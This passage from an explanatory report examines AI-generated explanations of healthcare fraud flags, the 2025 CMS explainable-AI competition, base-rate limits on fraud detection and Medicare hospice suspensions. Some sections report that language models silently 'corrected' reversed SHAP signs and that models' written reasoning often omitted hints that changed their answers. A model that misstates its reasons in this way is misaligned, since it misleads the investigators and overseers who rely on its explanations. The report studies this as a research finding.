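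In medicine, *NEURON* (2026) reports that narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP values. The narratives mentioned features that carried 94 percent of the total SHAP weight, but a text can mention a feature and still describe its effect wrongly.

### Whether the text matches the SHAP values

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write narratives explaining predictions about house prices, students, mushrooms and PDF files, and also to grade them. It did not test the narratives on readers. On 50 items that people had already labelled, GPT-4o's accuracy grades matched the human labels 96 percent of the time. But the researchers had revised the grading instructions until agreement reached at least 95 percent on those same items, so it would probably be lower on new ones.

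With the basic prompt, the grader rated every narrative accurate. When the researchers added five hand-written examples to set the style, the average accuracy score fell to 78 percent of the maximum. At least some of the low scores in the study were the grader's mistakes. For example, it rejected a text that correctly reported that, according to the SHAP values, having no smell made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous.

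Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues made the check more mechanical. A second language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and an ordinary program compares them with the SHAP table:

accuracy = items that match the table / items stated in the text

The formula ignores values that the text leaves out, so a paragraph about Mill Lane that gives 24 visits correctly but describes the codes only as "expensive" scores 1/1, or 100 percent, for the accuracy of its values. In a test, the method caught all 60 narratives written from scrambled SHAP values and wrongly rejected one of 53 correct ones. It also found errors or unclear wording in seven of 60 narratives that the researchers had written.

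The researchers then reversed the sign of every SHAP value in the prompt, so that scoring goals, for example, would lower a team's chance of an award. The language models should have reported the reversed signs, but they restored the original sign for 15 to 31 percent of the features. When the values were not reversed, they got at most about 4 percent of signs wrong. The researchers suspect that the models replaced unreasonable input with something more plausible.

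In fraud detection, an unexpected plus or minus sign on a feature's contribution may be the only clue to a fault. Suppose wrong labels have taught a classifier that billing for more than 24 hours of care in a day makes fraud less likely. A manager who saw that in a SHAP table would investigate, but a language model might "correct" the sign in its explanation and hide the problem.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) found similar errors with unaltered SHAP values. Five language models explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The share of correct signs ranged from 71.2 percent for GPT-4o mini to 98.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86 percent of the sign errors, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. For example, some students who had never failed a class were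 described as having "faced challenges in the past".

Some of these errors affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini usually described one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage when it was an advantage, and more women than men had that much experience. It therefore got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37 percent of women in the employment data, compared with 70 percent of men. The two most expensive models showed no significant differences between women and men. Such an error could make a fact that lowered an accused provider's score look like evidence against it.

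Automatic feedback can remove many errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 narratives, 31 of them unfaithful. This was the worst of four sets, chosen to leave room for improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a list of the errors and revised the texts, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30, by its own count, to three. A further step to make the text flow better lowered the accuracy of the ranking on four of the five datasets.

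The same kind of checker found the errors and counted those that remained. He and Martens noticed that it sometimes rejected correct narratives, but they did not look for errors it had missed, because checking all the accepted texts by hand was impractical. More than three narratives could therefore be unfaithful.

### Whether readers make better decisions

A readable and accurate explanation may still not help people catch a wrong flag. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but their average accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that when a language model explained its own answers, people followed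 both correct and incorrect answers more often.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result with questions from the US law school admission test. People were right 48.5 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5 percent when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw explanations also corrected more of the AI's mistakes, 47.5 percent against 27.5 percent, but still missed more than half.

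Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability may explain the difference. An admission-test question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, but a paragraph about Mill Lane's billing contains no evidence of whether the visits took place.

### When the language model makes the judgement

In the systems described so far, a separate model produces the score and the language model only describes it. A payer could instead ask the language model whether a claim looks fraudulent, and why. *AuditCopilot* (2025) takes this approach with company ledgers and reports that language models detected anomalies about as well as standard methods. However, *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that language models perform poorly when applied directly to tables of transactions, because there are many features, very few frauds and little context.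 *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a larger role in card-fraud investigations, where they automate key steps and write the report.

When a language model describes SHAP values, anyone can compare its text with the table of values. Its reasons are harder to check when it makes the judgement itself, because there is no table and the reasons are simply more text from the same model. It might write that it flagged the Mill Lane clinic for its many visits when the clinic's name or neighbourhood caused the flag.

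*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a language model's reasons as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP values calculated for its predictions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which also uses financial data, asks language models whether a feature has a positive, negative or neutral effect. A mismatch with SHAP is a useful warning that the stated reasons may not reflect what drove the prediction. A match is weaker evidence, since a language model could name visits per patient because they sound suspicious and agree with SHAP only by coincidence.

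A more direct test is to change one detail and run the model again. If changing only Mill Lane's name reverses the decision, but the stated reasons mention only visits, those reasons leave out something that determined the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on multiple-choice questions, not claims, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to the questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but a payer would have to test that on its own claims.

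### Which checks need a person

| Check | Who or what can do it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers, directions and order match the SHAP table? | Software | It may misread an ambiguous sentence |
| Does the text mention only features in the table? | Software | A listed feature may come with an invented cause |
| Does the text add a motive or an accusation? | Software can pick out doubtful sentences, but a person should decide | A plausible guess is easy to overlook |
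| Do readers understand it as intended? | A test with readers | They may understand it and still decide badly |
| Is the comparison group fair to this provider? | Someone who knows the providers | The data may lack the relevant difference, such as stroke patients |
| Did the visits take place? | An investigator with records and testimony | The records may be incomplete |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to automate the third check with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a sequence of words. Perplexity rose for 42 of the 47 individual assumptions they rewrote to be unreasonable. It did not rise consistently for narratives based on reversed SHAP values, probably because the language models had worded them plausibly. For example, "The clinic schedules extra visits to increase its income" is an ordinary sentence, so a perplexity check would be unlikely to catch it.

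Developers can also limit what the language model writes. The prompt in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* forbids speculation beyond the case data, and people review the narratives periodically. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) argues that the fraud-analysis workflow should include validation by fixed rules. A template such as "[Feature] added [number] points" is stricter because it leaves no room for an invented motive. *ChequeMark* argues for a language model instead because it adapts the wording to each fraud pattern, but that freedom also lets the model add claims the data don't support.

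None of these limits improves the SHAP values themselves. The faithful paragraph about Mill Lane includes the correct values, +35 and +25, but omits that neither feature alone would have triggered the flag. The values would also change with a different comparison group, and sometimes with different software, even if a language model described each set perfectly. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* compared SHAP programs built for particular types of model with a general-purpose one on 200 cases and found only moderate agreement.

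A faithful explanation may even make bad data harder to notice. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's electricity use. They falsified the past readings so that use looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, then had language models describe the resulting SHAP values. Other runs of the same models, standing in for human readers, judged whether each forecast was reliable. These runs identified 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts without the explanation and 15 percent with it. People might respond differently, and electricity forecasts are very different from health claims. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation.

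A payer would need a similar warning for billing data. If a processing error had doubled Mill Lane's visits from 12 to 24 per patient, the SHAP table and the paragraph would both contain the wrong figure, and software that compared them would not detect the error.

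## The US Medicare competition for explainable fraud detection

In 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) held a competition, the Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off, to find explainable AI for Medicare. It asked for systems that could find anomalies in claims, reduce manual work and keep people involved in decisions. CMS received 259 entries from technology firms, universities and others, according to its summary report, *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026). Methods in the entries included billing rules, SHAP values and summaries by language models.

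### What CMS judged

A panel of outside experts first scored written proposals on five criteria worth 20 percent each: relevance and impact, innovation and technical merit, explainability and interpretability, feasibility, and the clarity and quality of the submission. The criteria did not include accuracy, which the panel could not have measured because the entrants had not yet received the competition's data.

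Explainability carried no more weight in the scoring than the clarity of the proposal. A proposal with no marks for explainability and full marks for everything else would have scored 80 percent, ahead of one that earned 75 percent on every criterion.

Rules were the most common way to explain a flag, appearing in 53 percent of entries. SHAP or LIME appeared in 50 percent, and methods that map networks of providers in 49 percent. Many teams combined methods, so the figures add up to more than 100 percent. They cover what developers proposed and don't measure whether investigators found it useful.

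CMS then gave ten finalists the 2022 to 2024 claims of a random 5 percent sample of Medicare patients. The claims covered hospice care, medical equipment and Part B, which pays for doctors' services and other outpatient care. According to the competition's website, the finalists had from 30 October to 1 December to analyse them. CMS chose the actuarial firm Milliman as the winner on the panel's recommendation. CMS does not explain in its report how the panel scored this second phase.

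A 5 percent sample gives a poor view of small providers. It would include about four of Alder Street's 80 patients. The chance of missing all 30 stroke patients would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If it missed them all, the clinic would seem to have an ordinary number of visits per patient. This is much less of a problem for large laboratories and equipment suppliers, which have enough patients in the sample.

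### What the finalists showed investigators

Many finalists built interactive dashboards, and others drew networks of suspicious providers. Some used SHAP to show which features mattered most, or language models to interpret the output. CMS describes each system in its team leader's own words:

- Cormac gave investigators a score, an explanation in ordinary language and the type of fraud it suspected.
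- KPMG checked unusual billing against a map of policy rules, looked at when it happened, and had a language model write up the results. Of the ten, this system seems closest to Clais.
- Visual Connections designed the screen around an analyst's daily work before it built the models behind it.
- A team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, concentrated on eye care, where it had the clinical expertise to judge what normal practice looks like.
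- MindPetal asked an AI agent to act as a CMS claims investigator and show its work. The company says the agent corroborated its earlier network analysis, but it had given the agent data from that same analysis, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The finalists were more willing to use language models than payers were. GAO reported in March 2026 that neither Medicare nor the private payers it interviewed used generative AI to identify potential fraud. Some interviewees worried that such systems would produce biased leads or make up results.

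The problem the finalists reported most often was billing for unnecessary services, which they could only suspect without the medical records. CMS officials tried the systems at exhibition booths in December and questioned the teams. The report describes no test of whether investigators understood the explanations or made better decisions with them.

### Milliman's score and evidence package

Milliman gives each provider a single risk score that combines several kinds of anomaly. Adam Hearn, a data scientist at the firm, described four of these kinds at a conference in April 2026, and his slides appear in *Prepare to Swarm* (Schellhase, 2026). The last column of the table below shows what each might pick up at Alder Street if all the clinic's visits were real.

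| Dimension | What it measures | Alder Street in summer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Payments and services per patient, adjusted for how sick the patients are | $3,000 per patient, up from $1,200 |
| Behavioural | How far billing is concentrated in a few services, and how much the mix changes each month | The same services as before |
| Beneficiary | How unequally spending is spread across patients, and how fast it rises | 30 of the 80 patients account for three-quarters of the billing |
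| Network | Shared patients and referral patterns | 30 patients who all used the same hospital before |

The beneficiary dimension uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every patient costs the same and approaches 1 when one patient accounts for all the spending. With two groups of patients, it equals the expensive group's share of spending minus its share of patients. At Alder Street that is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, up from 0 in spring, assuming every patient had 12 visits then. The figure is correct, but it would be the same whether the 30 expensive patients were real or the clinic had invented them.

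Milliman calls its system a "glass box" because an investigator can break the score down into its parts. Suppose the financial dimension counts for 40 percent and the other three for 20 percent each, and Alder Street scores 95, 40, 85 and 50 on them in the order of the table:

0.4 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 73

An investigator could see that the financial dimension contributed 38 of the 73 points and could check the sum, but she could not check whether 40 percent was a sensible weight. These weights are invented because neither CMS's report nor Hearn's slides give the real ones.

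The evidence package is a brief for investigators and compliance officers that accompanies the score. It shows what is normal for the provider's peers, which measures led to the flag, which other providers share its patients and how much money is at stake. The examples in Hearn's slides use synthetic data, so they do not show how clear a package for a real provider would be.

If a package like this led Alder Street's investigator to the 30 patients behind the increase, it could help her more than a SHAP chart would, because she could then phone some of them. In Hearn's slides, people decide whether unusual billing is fraud, waste or legitimate variation.

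PBACO, a network of healthcare providers that presented at the same session, reports a company to the authorities only after at least seven patients have confirmed the problem, for example by saying they never received the equipment billed in their names. It reported 289 companies between 2021 and April 2026.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*, Hearn said that systems without clinical context can wrongly flag providers who treat sicker patients. Milliman's adjustment for sickness should help prevent this. If the system predicted 12 visits for an ordinary patient and 60 for a stroke patient, it would predict 50 × 12 + 30 × 60 = 2,400 visits for Alder Street, which is the number the clinic billed. Without the adjustment, it would predict 80 × 12 = 960.

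However, the finalists had only claims data, so the adjustment presumably relies on diagnoses that providers report themselves. A clinic that bills for visits that never happened can also report false diagnoses, such as strokes, to justify them.

### What the $17.4 billion represents

In the sample, Milliman found that Medicare had paid $870 million to the top 0.5 percent of anomalous providers, ranked by risk score. Because the sample covered one patient in 20, the firm multiplied this by 20 and reported $17.4 billion in "potential financial exposure". The payments date from 2023 and 2024, so this is about $8.7 billion a year.

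The exposure is the money Medicare paid to high-ranking providers, including any payments for proper care. If a laboratory received $10 million and $1 million of that was for tests it never ran, the exposure is $10 million. Alder Street would add its full $240,000 even if every visit took place. Any ranking also has a top 0.5 percent, so the same calculation would produce a large figure even if Medicare had no fraud.

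The design of the ranking also affects the total. CMS says Milliman weighted and scaled its scores by financial value to sort providers into tiers. Tier 1, the highest, contained 0.16 percent of providers but 21.5 percent of paid claims in the sample, or $14.9 billion when scaled up. This weighting moves providers who receive large sums toward the top. That is sensible for deciding where to look first, but the concentration of money in Tier 1 is not evidence of fraud.

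Multiplying by 20 can also overstate the exposure from small providers. Suppose the sample happened to include four of Alder Street's patients, all recovering from strokes. Their visits would cost $24,000, which scales up to $480,000, twice what the clinic billed. Other small clinics would appear to have billed less than they did, but they would be less likely to rank near the top, so the errors would not cancel out there.

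### Five matches without a denominator

Milliman also says its system independently identified providers under investigation by the Justice Department, and that this reinforces the model's "precision". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and calculating it requires knowing how many flags were checked.

Hearn's slides list five selected cases under the heading of blind validation. They include a group of Texas laboratories whose owner faces charges over a $79 million testing scheme, a heart-scan provider that settled for $85 million and an equipment supplier that settled a kickback case for $17 million. Their risk scores ranged from 94.90 to 100. The model had no fraud labels and no information about investigations, so it could not simply have learned the answers. But the slides do not give the number of high-ranking providers checked, and the result depends heavily on it:

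| Providers checked | Matches | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2,240 | 5 | 0.2% |

The last row is based on the assumptions that someone checked all of Tier 1 and that Tier 1 contains 0.16 percent of the 1.4 million providers Medicare pays. Even if both are true, the share matched to Justice Department cases would not measure the model's accuracy, because those cases are as imperfect a label for fraud here as in the hospital study by Shekhar and colleagues.

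It would also help to know how many prosecuted providers the system ranked low. In a single national operation in 2025, the Justice Department charged 324 defendants over $14.6 billion in false claims, according to testimony to Congress published by the US health department (HHS, 2026). The five matches were chosen from the system's successes, so they don't show how many such cases it would miss.

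The slides don't compare the system with a simpler method either. The five cases involved sums from $8.7 million to $100 million, so listing the providers with the highest or fastest-growing payments might have found them too. Investigators had already found all five, so the matches cannot show that the system detects schemes CMS would otherwise miss.

Like Park and Brociner's score, a Milliman score of 99.64 is not a probability of fraud.

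Milliman says the evidence package reduces false positives, but neither that announcement nor CMS's summary report gives an error rate. The firm's later announcement of its win, the GovCIO interview and the April slides also give no error rate, and they report no test with investigators. GovCIO reported that CMS would use the system, but CMS has committed only to assessing which of the competition's approaches suit its existing platforms.

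### Why most flags can be wrong

A fraud detector can seem accurate and still be wrong about most of the providers it flags. Suppose 1 percent of a programme's 10,000 providers are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent providers and 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
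| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or 14 percent. The model makes few mistakes per honest provider, but there are 99 honest providers for every fraudulent one. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of providers who are fraudulent, s is the share of those that the model flags, and f is the share of honest providers that it flags.

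Finding more of the fraud would barely change the share of flags that are correct. If the model caught all 100 fraudulent providers, 17 percent of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80 but flagged only 1 percent of honest providers, 45 percent would be correct. A vendor's detection rate therefore tells a programme manager little without the false alarm rate.

As with SHAP charts, the evidence packages for the 495 honest providers could look as convincing as those for the 80 providers flagged correctly. The packages would be useful if they helped investigators see which flags were wrong. Suppose that after reading them, investigators dismissed 300 of the 495 false flags and only four of the 80 correct ones. Of the 271 flags left, 76 would be correct, or 28 percent, twice the original share.

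A national programme also can't investigate everyone a model like this would flag. HHS counted 2,979,803 providers and suppliers enrolled in traditional Medicare in March 2026. Flagging 5.75 percent of them, as in the example, would produce about 171,000 flags. CMS investigated 7,701 providers and suppliers in 2025, according to its annual report, *Crushing Fraud*. The accuracy of the highest-ranked flags matters most to CMS, and it may differ a lot from the average for all flags.

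### How to test such a system in the field

A sound test would send both flagged and unflagged providers to reviewers who didn't know which were which. Using the same invented programme, it could work as follows:

1. The developers fix the model and its threshold, then score all 10,000 providers. Nobody may adjust either afterwards.
2. An independent team draws 300 of the 575 flagged providers and 300 of the 9,425 unflagged ones at random.
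3. Experienced reviewers investigate all 600 without seeing the scores. For each provider, they examine a random sample of claims, read the medical records and interview patients. They classify the billing as proper, mistaken, wasteful, abusive or probably fraudulent, or record that they cannot tell.
4. Two reviewers judge each provider separately, and a third settles disagreements.
5. Other investigators, who have not seen these results, decide whether to open a case on each provider and what evidence to request. The team randomly assigns them to work with the billing data alone, the data and score, the data, score and evidence package, or a placebo package with irrelevant facts.
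6. The team compares their decisions with the reviewers' findings.

The first four steps test the model, and the last two test the explanation. The software should also produce packages for unflagged providers, so that investigators can't identify the flagged ones by whether they have a package. According to Milliman's summary, its system produces a package for every provider, so this should be possible. The team would also need to weight each unflagged provider more heavily in the results, because the 300 represent a much larger group.

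A review of 300 flagged providers would estimate the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. The unflagged group is harder to assess because only 20 of its 9,425 providers are fraudulent. A random sample of 300 has a slightly better than even chance of containing none of them.

Even if that sample contained no fraud, the model could still have missed some. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the fraud rate among unflagged providers at 3 divided by the sample size, or 1 percent here. At that rate, the model would have missed 94 fraudulent providers, and its detection rate could be as low as 80 / (80 + 94), or 46 percent. A larger sample would narrow this range. The team could also sample more heavily just below the threshold, where it would expect more missed cases, as long as it adjusted the results for the oversampling.

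If each full review took 20 hours, having two reviewers assess each of 600 providers would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of work for one person. That is a lot of work, but CMS's contracts with its five regional fraud investigators averaged $137 million a year between fiscal 2022 and 2024. The reviews would also burden honest providers with requests for records, so the sample should be no larger than the test needs.

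### What CMS reports about its own models

CMS had 280 models in its Fraud Prevention System in April 2026 and more than 300 by November, according to ExecutiveGov. Bethany Messick, a CMS official, said that investigators review the alerts and that analysts, not AI tools, make the final decisions affecting payments.

However, CMS said in slides presented in April that it is converting some models into prepayment edits that automatically deny claims associated with extreme billing. Nobody considers the provider's circumstances before an automatic denial. GAO describes the system's edits as enforcing coverage requirements rather than acting on the likelihood of fraud, so CMS's justification for each new limit would matter.

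The agency publishes large savings figures, but they measure different things:

| Reported savings | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| $41.9 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Savings that CMS credits to technology-driven programme integrity |
| $26.3 billion | Fiscal 2024 | All of CMS's Medicare programme integrity work |
| $11.9 billion | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | Potentially fraudulent payments prevented through contractors' fraud cases |
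| $2.06 billion | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | The part of the $11.9 billion linked to the Fraud Prevention System |

The second figure comes from CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025). It includes savings from coding checks, from audits of providers' cost reports, and from bills that another insurer should have paid, none of which requires a fraud model. The first figure probably measures the same kinds of savings. ExecutiveGov reports that Kimberly Brandt, CMS's deputy administrator, called it a 59 percent increase. Adding 59 percent to $26.3 billion gives $41.8 billion.

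The last two rows come from GAO, which did not independently corroborate CMS's estimates. Much of the money is a projection of what Medicare would have paid if CMS had not acted. About $7 billion of the $11.9 billion came from removing providers in fiscal 2024 in cases not linked to the Fraud Prevention System, mostly over a single urinary catheter scheme.

Peraton, the contractor that runs the system, claims it saved $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS sets up real-time medical fraud center with DOGE*. GAO's figures for fiscal 2024 are $786 million from linked cases and $207 million from automatic edits. The periods and definitions may differ. None of these figures measures how many honest providers the models flagged.

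None of these publications gives a false-positive rate for the Fraud Prevention System, and the 2025 totals are not enough to calculate one. CMS investigated 7,701 providers and suppliers, and law enforcement accepted 372 referrals, but the other cases may have ended in repayment, removal from Medicare or no action, or may still have been open. CMS already tracks the leads from each model and the actions that follow, so it could publish how often each model's leads end without action. That would be a useful start, although an action does not prove fraud.

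The closest figure to a published success rate is for new providers. Brandt described an algorithm that compares them with existing ones, and CMS then monitors those it flags for six months. About 67 percent of the flagged providers have since lost their enrolment for noncompliance. That is much higher than the rate in the invented example, but noncompliance is not necessarily fraud, and six months of close monitoring will uncover violations at many businesses. If CMS monitored a random group of unflagged new providers just as closely, the algorithm would have added little if 60 percent of them were removed, but would look very good if only 5 percent were.

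CMS has also tested AI on Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, in a pilot with Oracle in Indiana. The pilot checked claims before payment for inflated billing codes, services that nobody delivered and unusual geographic patterns. Brandt said in October 2026 that CMS would soon release the findings and was working on pilots with five more states. In November, ExecutiveGov still described the Indiana results as forthcoming. CMS intends to expand the approach nationally if the pilots succeed, so the results should include the number of flags, the share that reviewers upheld and the findings of a comparable review of unflagged providers.

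## What an accused provider is told: Medicare suspensions and European law

In spring 2026, CMS stopped paying hundreds of hospices in Los Angeles while it investigated them for fraud. A hospice cares for people whom a doctor expects to live six months or less. By 15 April, a White House task force led by Vice President JD Vance had suspended payments to 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies, up from 70 suspensions at the start of the month (Fox News, *Vance anti-fraud task force suspends 447 hospices in Los Angeles*). By 13 May, CMS (2026) counted 773 suspended hospices and 23 suspended agencies.

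Officials have given three different sums for these cases. The task force suspected more than $600 million in fraud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hundreds of hospice providers suspended in Los Angeles* (2026). In May, CMS said it had suspended $70 million in payments, or about $88,000 per provider. A CMS fact sheet links about 800 suspended providers with $1.4 billion in Medicare money. Only the $70 million measures the payments withheld. The larger sums may include payments for proper care, as Milliman's estimate of exposure did.

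There appears to be no public count of how many suspensions CMS has since lifted, and no published court ruling on the April suspensions.

### What is known about the role of AI

CMS reportedly relied in part on the task force's AI-assisted reviews of billing data, according to an alert from the law firm Duane Morris, *U.S. Government Puts Fraud And Abuse Focus On Hospice Care In California* (2026). The news aggregator Particle's summary of the first 70 suspensions, *Vance Task Force and CMS Suspend 70 L.A. Hospice and Home-Health Providers*, mentions an internal CMS system that flags suspicious claims and can block them. In Hospice News' *Behind the Scenes* (2026), a CMS spokesperson says AI has made fraud detection faster and more effective, but is describing the agency's work in general. None of these accounts shows that a model selected any particular hospice.

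The reason given to the hospices was much simpler. Their suspensions related to their live discharge rates for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Home Health Line's *CMS contractor suspending hospice payments based on discharge rates* (2026):

live discharge rate = discharges of living patients / all discharges, including deaths

A very high rate may mean that a hospice enrolled people who were not dying. The national average is roughly 19 percent, according to the law firm Hendershot Cowart in *Texas Hospice Agencies* (2026).

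Home Health Line reports that nobody outside the government knew the threshold for the California suspensions. Hendershot Cowart has seen letters to Texas hospices from the same contractor, Qlarant, and says Qlarant targeted rates of 90 percent or higher over 15 months. The California notices also covered 15 months, so Qlarant may have used the same threshold in both states.

Calculating this rate does not require AI, although a model may have helped choose which hospices to examine. If Qlarant suspended hospices because of the rate alone, a notice that gives the rate explains the decision faithfully. If a model with many features picked the hospices and the notice mentioned only the rate, the explanation would be plausible but not faithful. A suspended hospice cannot tell from the public record which happened.

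### When Medicare can suspend payments

Sections 405.370 to 405.375 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations let CMS withhold payment when there is a "credible allegation of fraud", before anyone has finished investigating. Under section 405.370, the allegation may come from any source and is credible if it has "indicia of reliability", or signs that it can be trusted.

The definition gives three examples of sources for an allegation, as listed in a legal guide in the National Law Review: hotline tips, claims data mining, and patterns from audits, lawsuits and investigations. Tips need further evidence to support them, but the definition sets no such condition for data mining. Hendershot Cowart concludes that data mining alone is enough. CMS must also consult the health department's inspector general, who could ask for more evidence.

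CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny a claim on analytics alone, yet a suspension based on analytics can stop payment for every claim a provider sends. A suspension differs legally from a denial because it is temporary, and CMS later releases the money after subtracting any overpayment, but a clinic may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

Suppose CMS suspended Alder Street because of its 30 visits per patient. The case would go through five stages:

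1. CMS decides whether to warn the clinic. It can skip advance notice if a warning would put Medicare's money at risk. In fraud cases it also directs the contractor on the timing and content of the notice, an arrangement that already existed in an older version of the Code of Federal Regulations.
2. The clinic may send a written rebuttal. Where there is advance notice, the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 C.F.R. § 405.374* allows at least 15 days, though the contractor may shorten this for cause. Hospices in Texas also had 15 days, according to Hendershot Cowart, but their payments had already stopped.
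3. The contractor has 15 days to decide on the rebuttal. Under section 405.375, it must then give specific findings on why the suspension began, continues or has ended.
4. Every 180 days, CMS considers whether there is good cause to end the suspension. It also asks law enforcement to certify that the investigation is continuing.
5. The suspension generally ends within 18 months. It can last longer if the inspector general is considering the case or the Justice Department asks for more time.

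The clinic may not learn exactly what it had to answer until after it has sent its rebuttal, because specific findings aren't required before then. For an ordinary suspension over a suspected overpayment, section 405.372 requires the contractor to give its reasons in the advance notice. For fraud, the section lets CMS decide what the notice says.

Alder Street billed $80,000 a month in summer. If Medicare covered all its patients and the clinic stayed as busy, a payment suspension would leave it about $480,000 short by the first 180-day review and $1.44 million short after 18 months.

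The provider could not appeal the suspension within Medicare, although it could appeal a later demand for repayment. Courts offer little help because Medicare law generally requires providers to finish the programme's own appeals before they sue, and no such appeal exists for a suspension. According to the National Law Review, requests for court orders against suspensions often fail because the court lacks jurisdiction, though bankruptcy courts have helped in limited circumstances. The guide also suggests asking CMS for a partial suspension, or for an emergency payment to cover wages.

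### Whether a hospice could answer from its notice

Some providers may have received no notice to respond to. *Capitol Corner* (2026), published by the state's home-care association, CAHSAH, reports that members described suspensions both with and without formal notice, and widespread confusion about what Qlarant's letters meant.

Other hospices received more detail. Conference slides by a consultant, Ahearn (2026, *Hospice*), quote a notice that included examples of claims and described the records the hospice should send. The slides also mention requests for records on five patients. Hendershot Cowart says that in Texas, Qlarant typically asked for records on ten claims within 30 days, including the doctor's certification that the patient was terminally ill. The letters warned that general denials would usually fail.

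| What a hospice needs to know | What it could learn from a detailed notice or published accounts |
|---|---|
| The measure behind the suspension | Its live discharge rate |
| The period covered | 15 months |
| How Qlarant calculated the rate | The hospice can do its own sum, but may not know how Qlarant counted transfers and repeat stays |
| The threshold | Unknown in California, apparently 90 percent in Texas |
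| The claims in doubt | A few examples |
| What evidence to send | Patient records, and reasons for the high rate |
| Whether a model used other data | No public information |

Quarry Hill, an invented hospice, had 60 discharges in 15 months. The patient was alive in 54 of them, a live-discharge rate of 90 percent. Quarry Hill could check that rate against its own records in an afternoon. It could also send the files for ten of the 54 cases and show that all ten patients had been terminally ill.

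Those ten files would be weak evidence about the other 44. Even if Qlarant had picked the ten at random, about 12 of the 54 patients could have been ineligible without any appearing in the sample. If Qlarant had picked the ten most suspicious cases, clean files would be much better evidence for Quarry Hill. To make that argument, the hospice would need to know how Qlarant chose the files.

A high rate can also have innocent causes. Loving Hands Hospice (2026), a suspended Los Angeles provider, disputes the allegations against it in a press release. It points out that hospices may have to discharge patients who improve, and that these patients may later return and die in hospice care. Such a patient still counts as a live discharge, even though the original prognosis may have been reasonable.

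This is a fair point, but it can't easily explain a rate of 90 percent. If every patient is discharged alive k times and then dies in the hospice's care, the rate is

k / (k + 1)

One live discharge per patient gives a live-discharge rate of 50 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take nine per patient, which is hardly possible in 15 months. Transfers, patients who decide to resume treatment and patients who improve and stay well could raise the rate further, so a hospice near 90 percent would need to show how many of its discharges were due to each cause.

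Such high rates are rare enough to deserve investigation. Hendershot Cowart reports testimony that at least 32 of the 1,366 hospices in Texas, about 2 percent, had rates above 90 percent, and seven of those had rates of 100 percent. But a high rate doesn't show whether a hospice lied about its patients, made poor prognoses or served an unusual group.

A hospice with a detailed notice can therefore rebut the allegations about particular claims, but it can't properly challenge the flag, because it doesn't know the threshold, the counting rules or whether anything else contributed. A SHAP chart would not help much either, because Quarry Hill already knows that its discharge rate is high and has to persuade someone that the reasons for it were honest.

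CMS already sends letters to hospice patients in Nevada and California asking them to confirm that they knowingly chose hospice care, Hospice News reports, and the replies could help settle such cases. If 20 of Quarry Hill's patients had replied that they had never heard of the hospice, that would be far stronger evidence than the discharge rate, and the notice could give the number without naming anyone. Replies confirming the choice would help Quarry Hill less, because a patient can knowingly choose hospice care without being terminally ill.

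### What providers say happened next

Loving Hands says it has used private money to pay for staff and patient care, and that some other hospices refused to take its patients because they feared scrutiny themselves. If so, the suspension affected patients before anyone had established fraud. CMS can decline to suspend a provider, or suspend only part of its payments, when patients would otherwise lose access to care.

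Nearly 150 providers joined a CAHSAH listening session about the suspensions. The National Alliance for Care at Home also objected to them in May, according to McKnight's Home Care's *Alliance Sounds Alarm Over Federal Payment Suspensions Tactic to Fight Hospice Fraud* (2026). A defence firm calls suspensions unwarranted in "far too many cases" in the National Law Review's *Hospice Medicare Suspension or Medicaid Suspension?* (2026).

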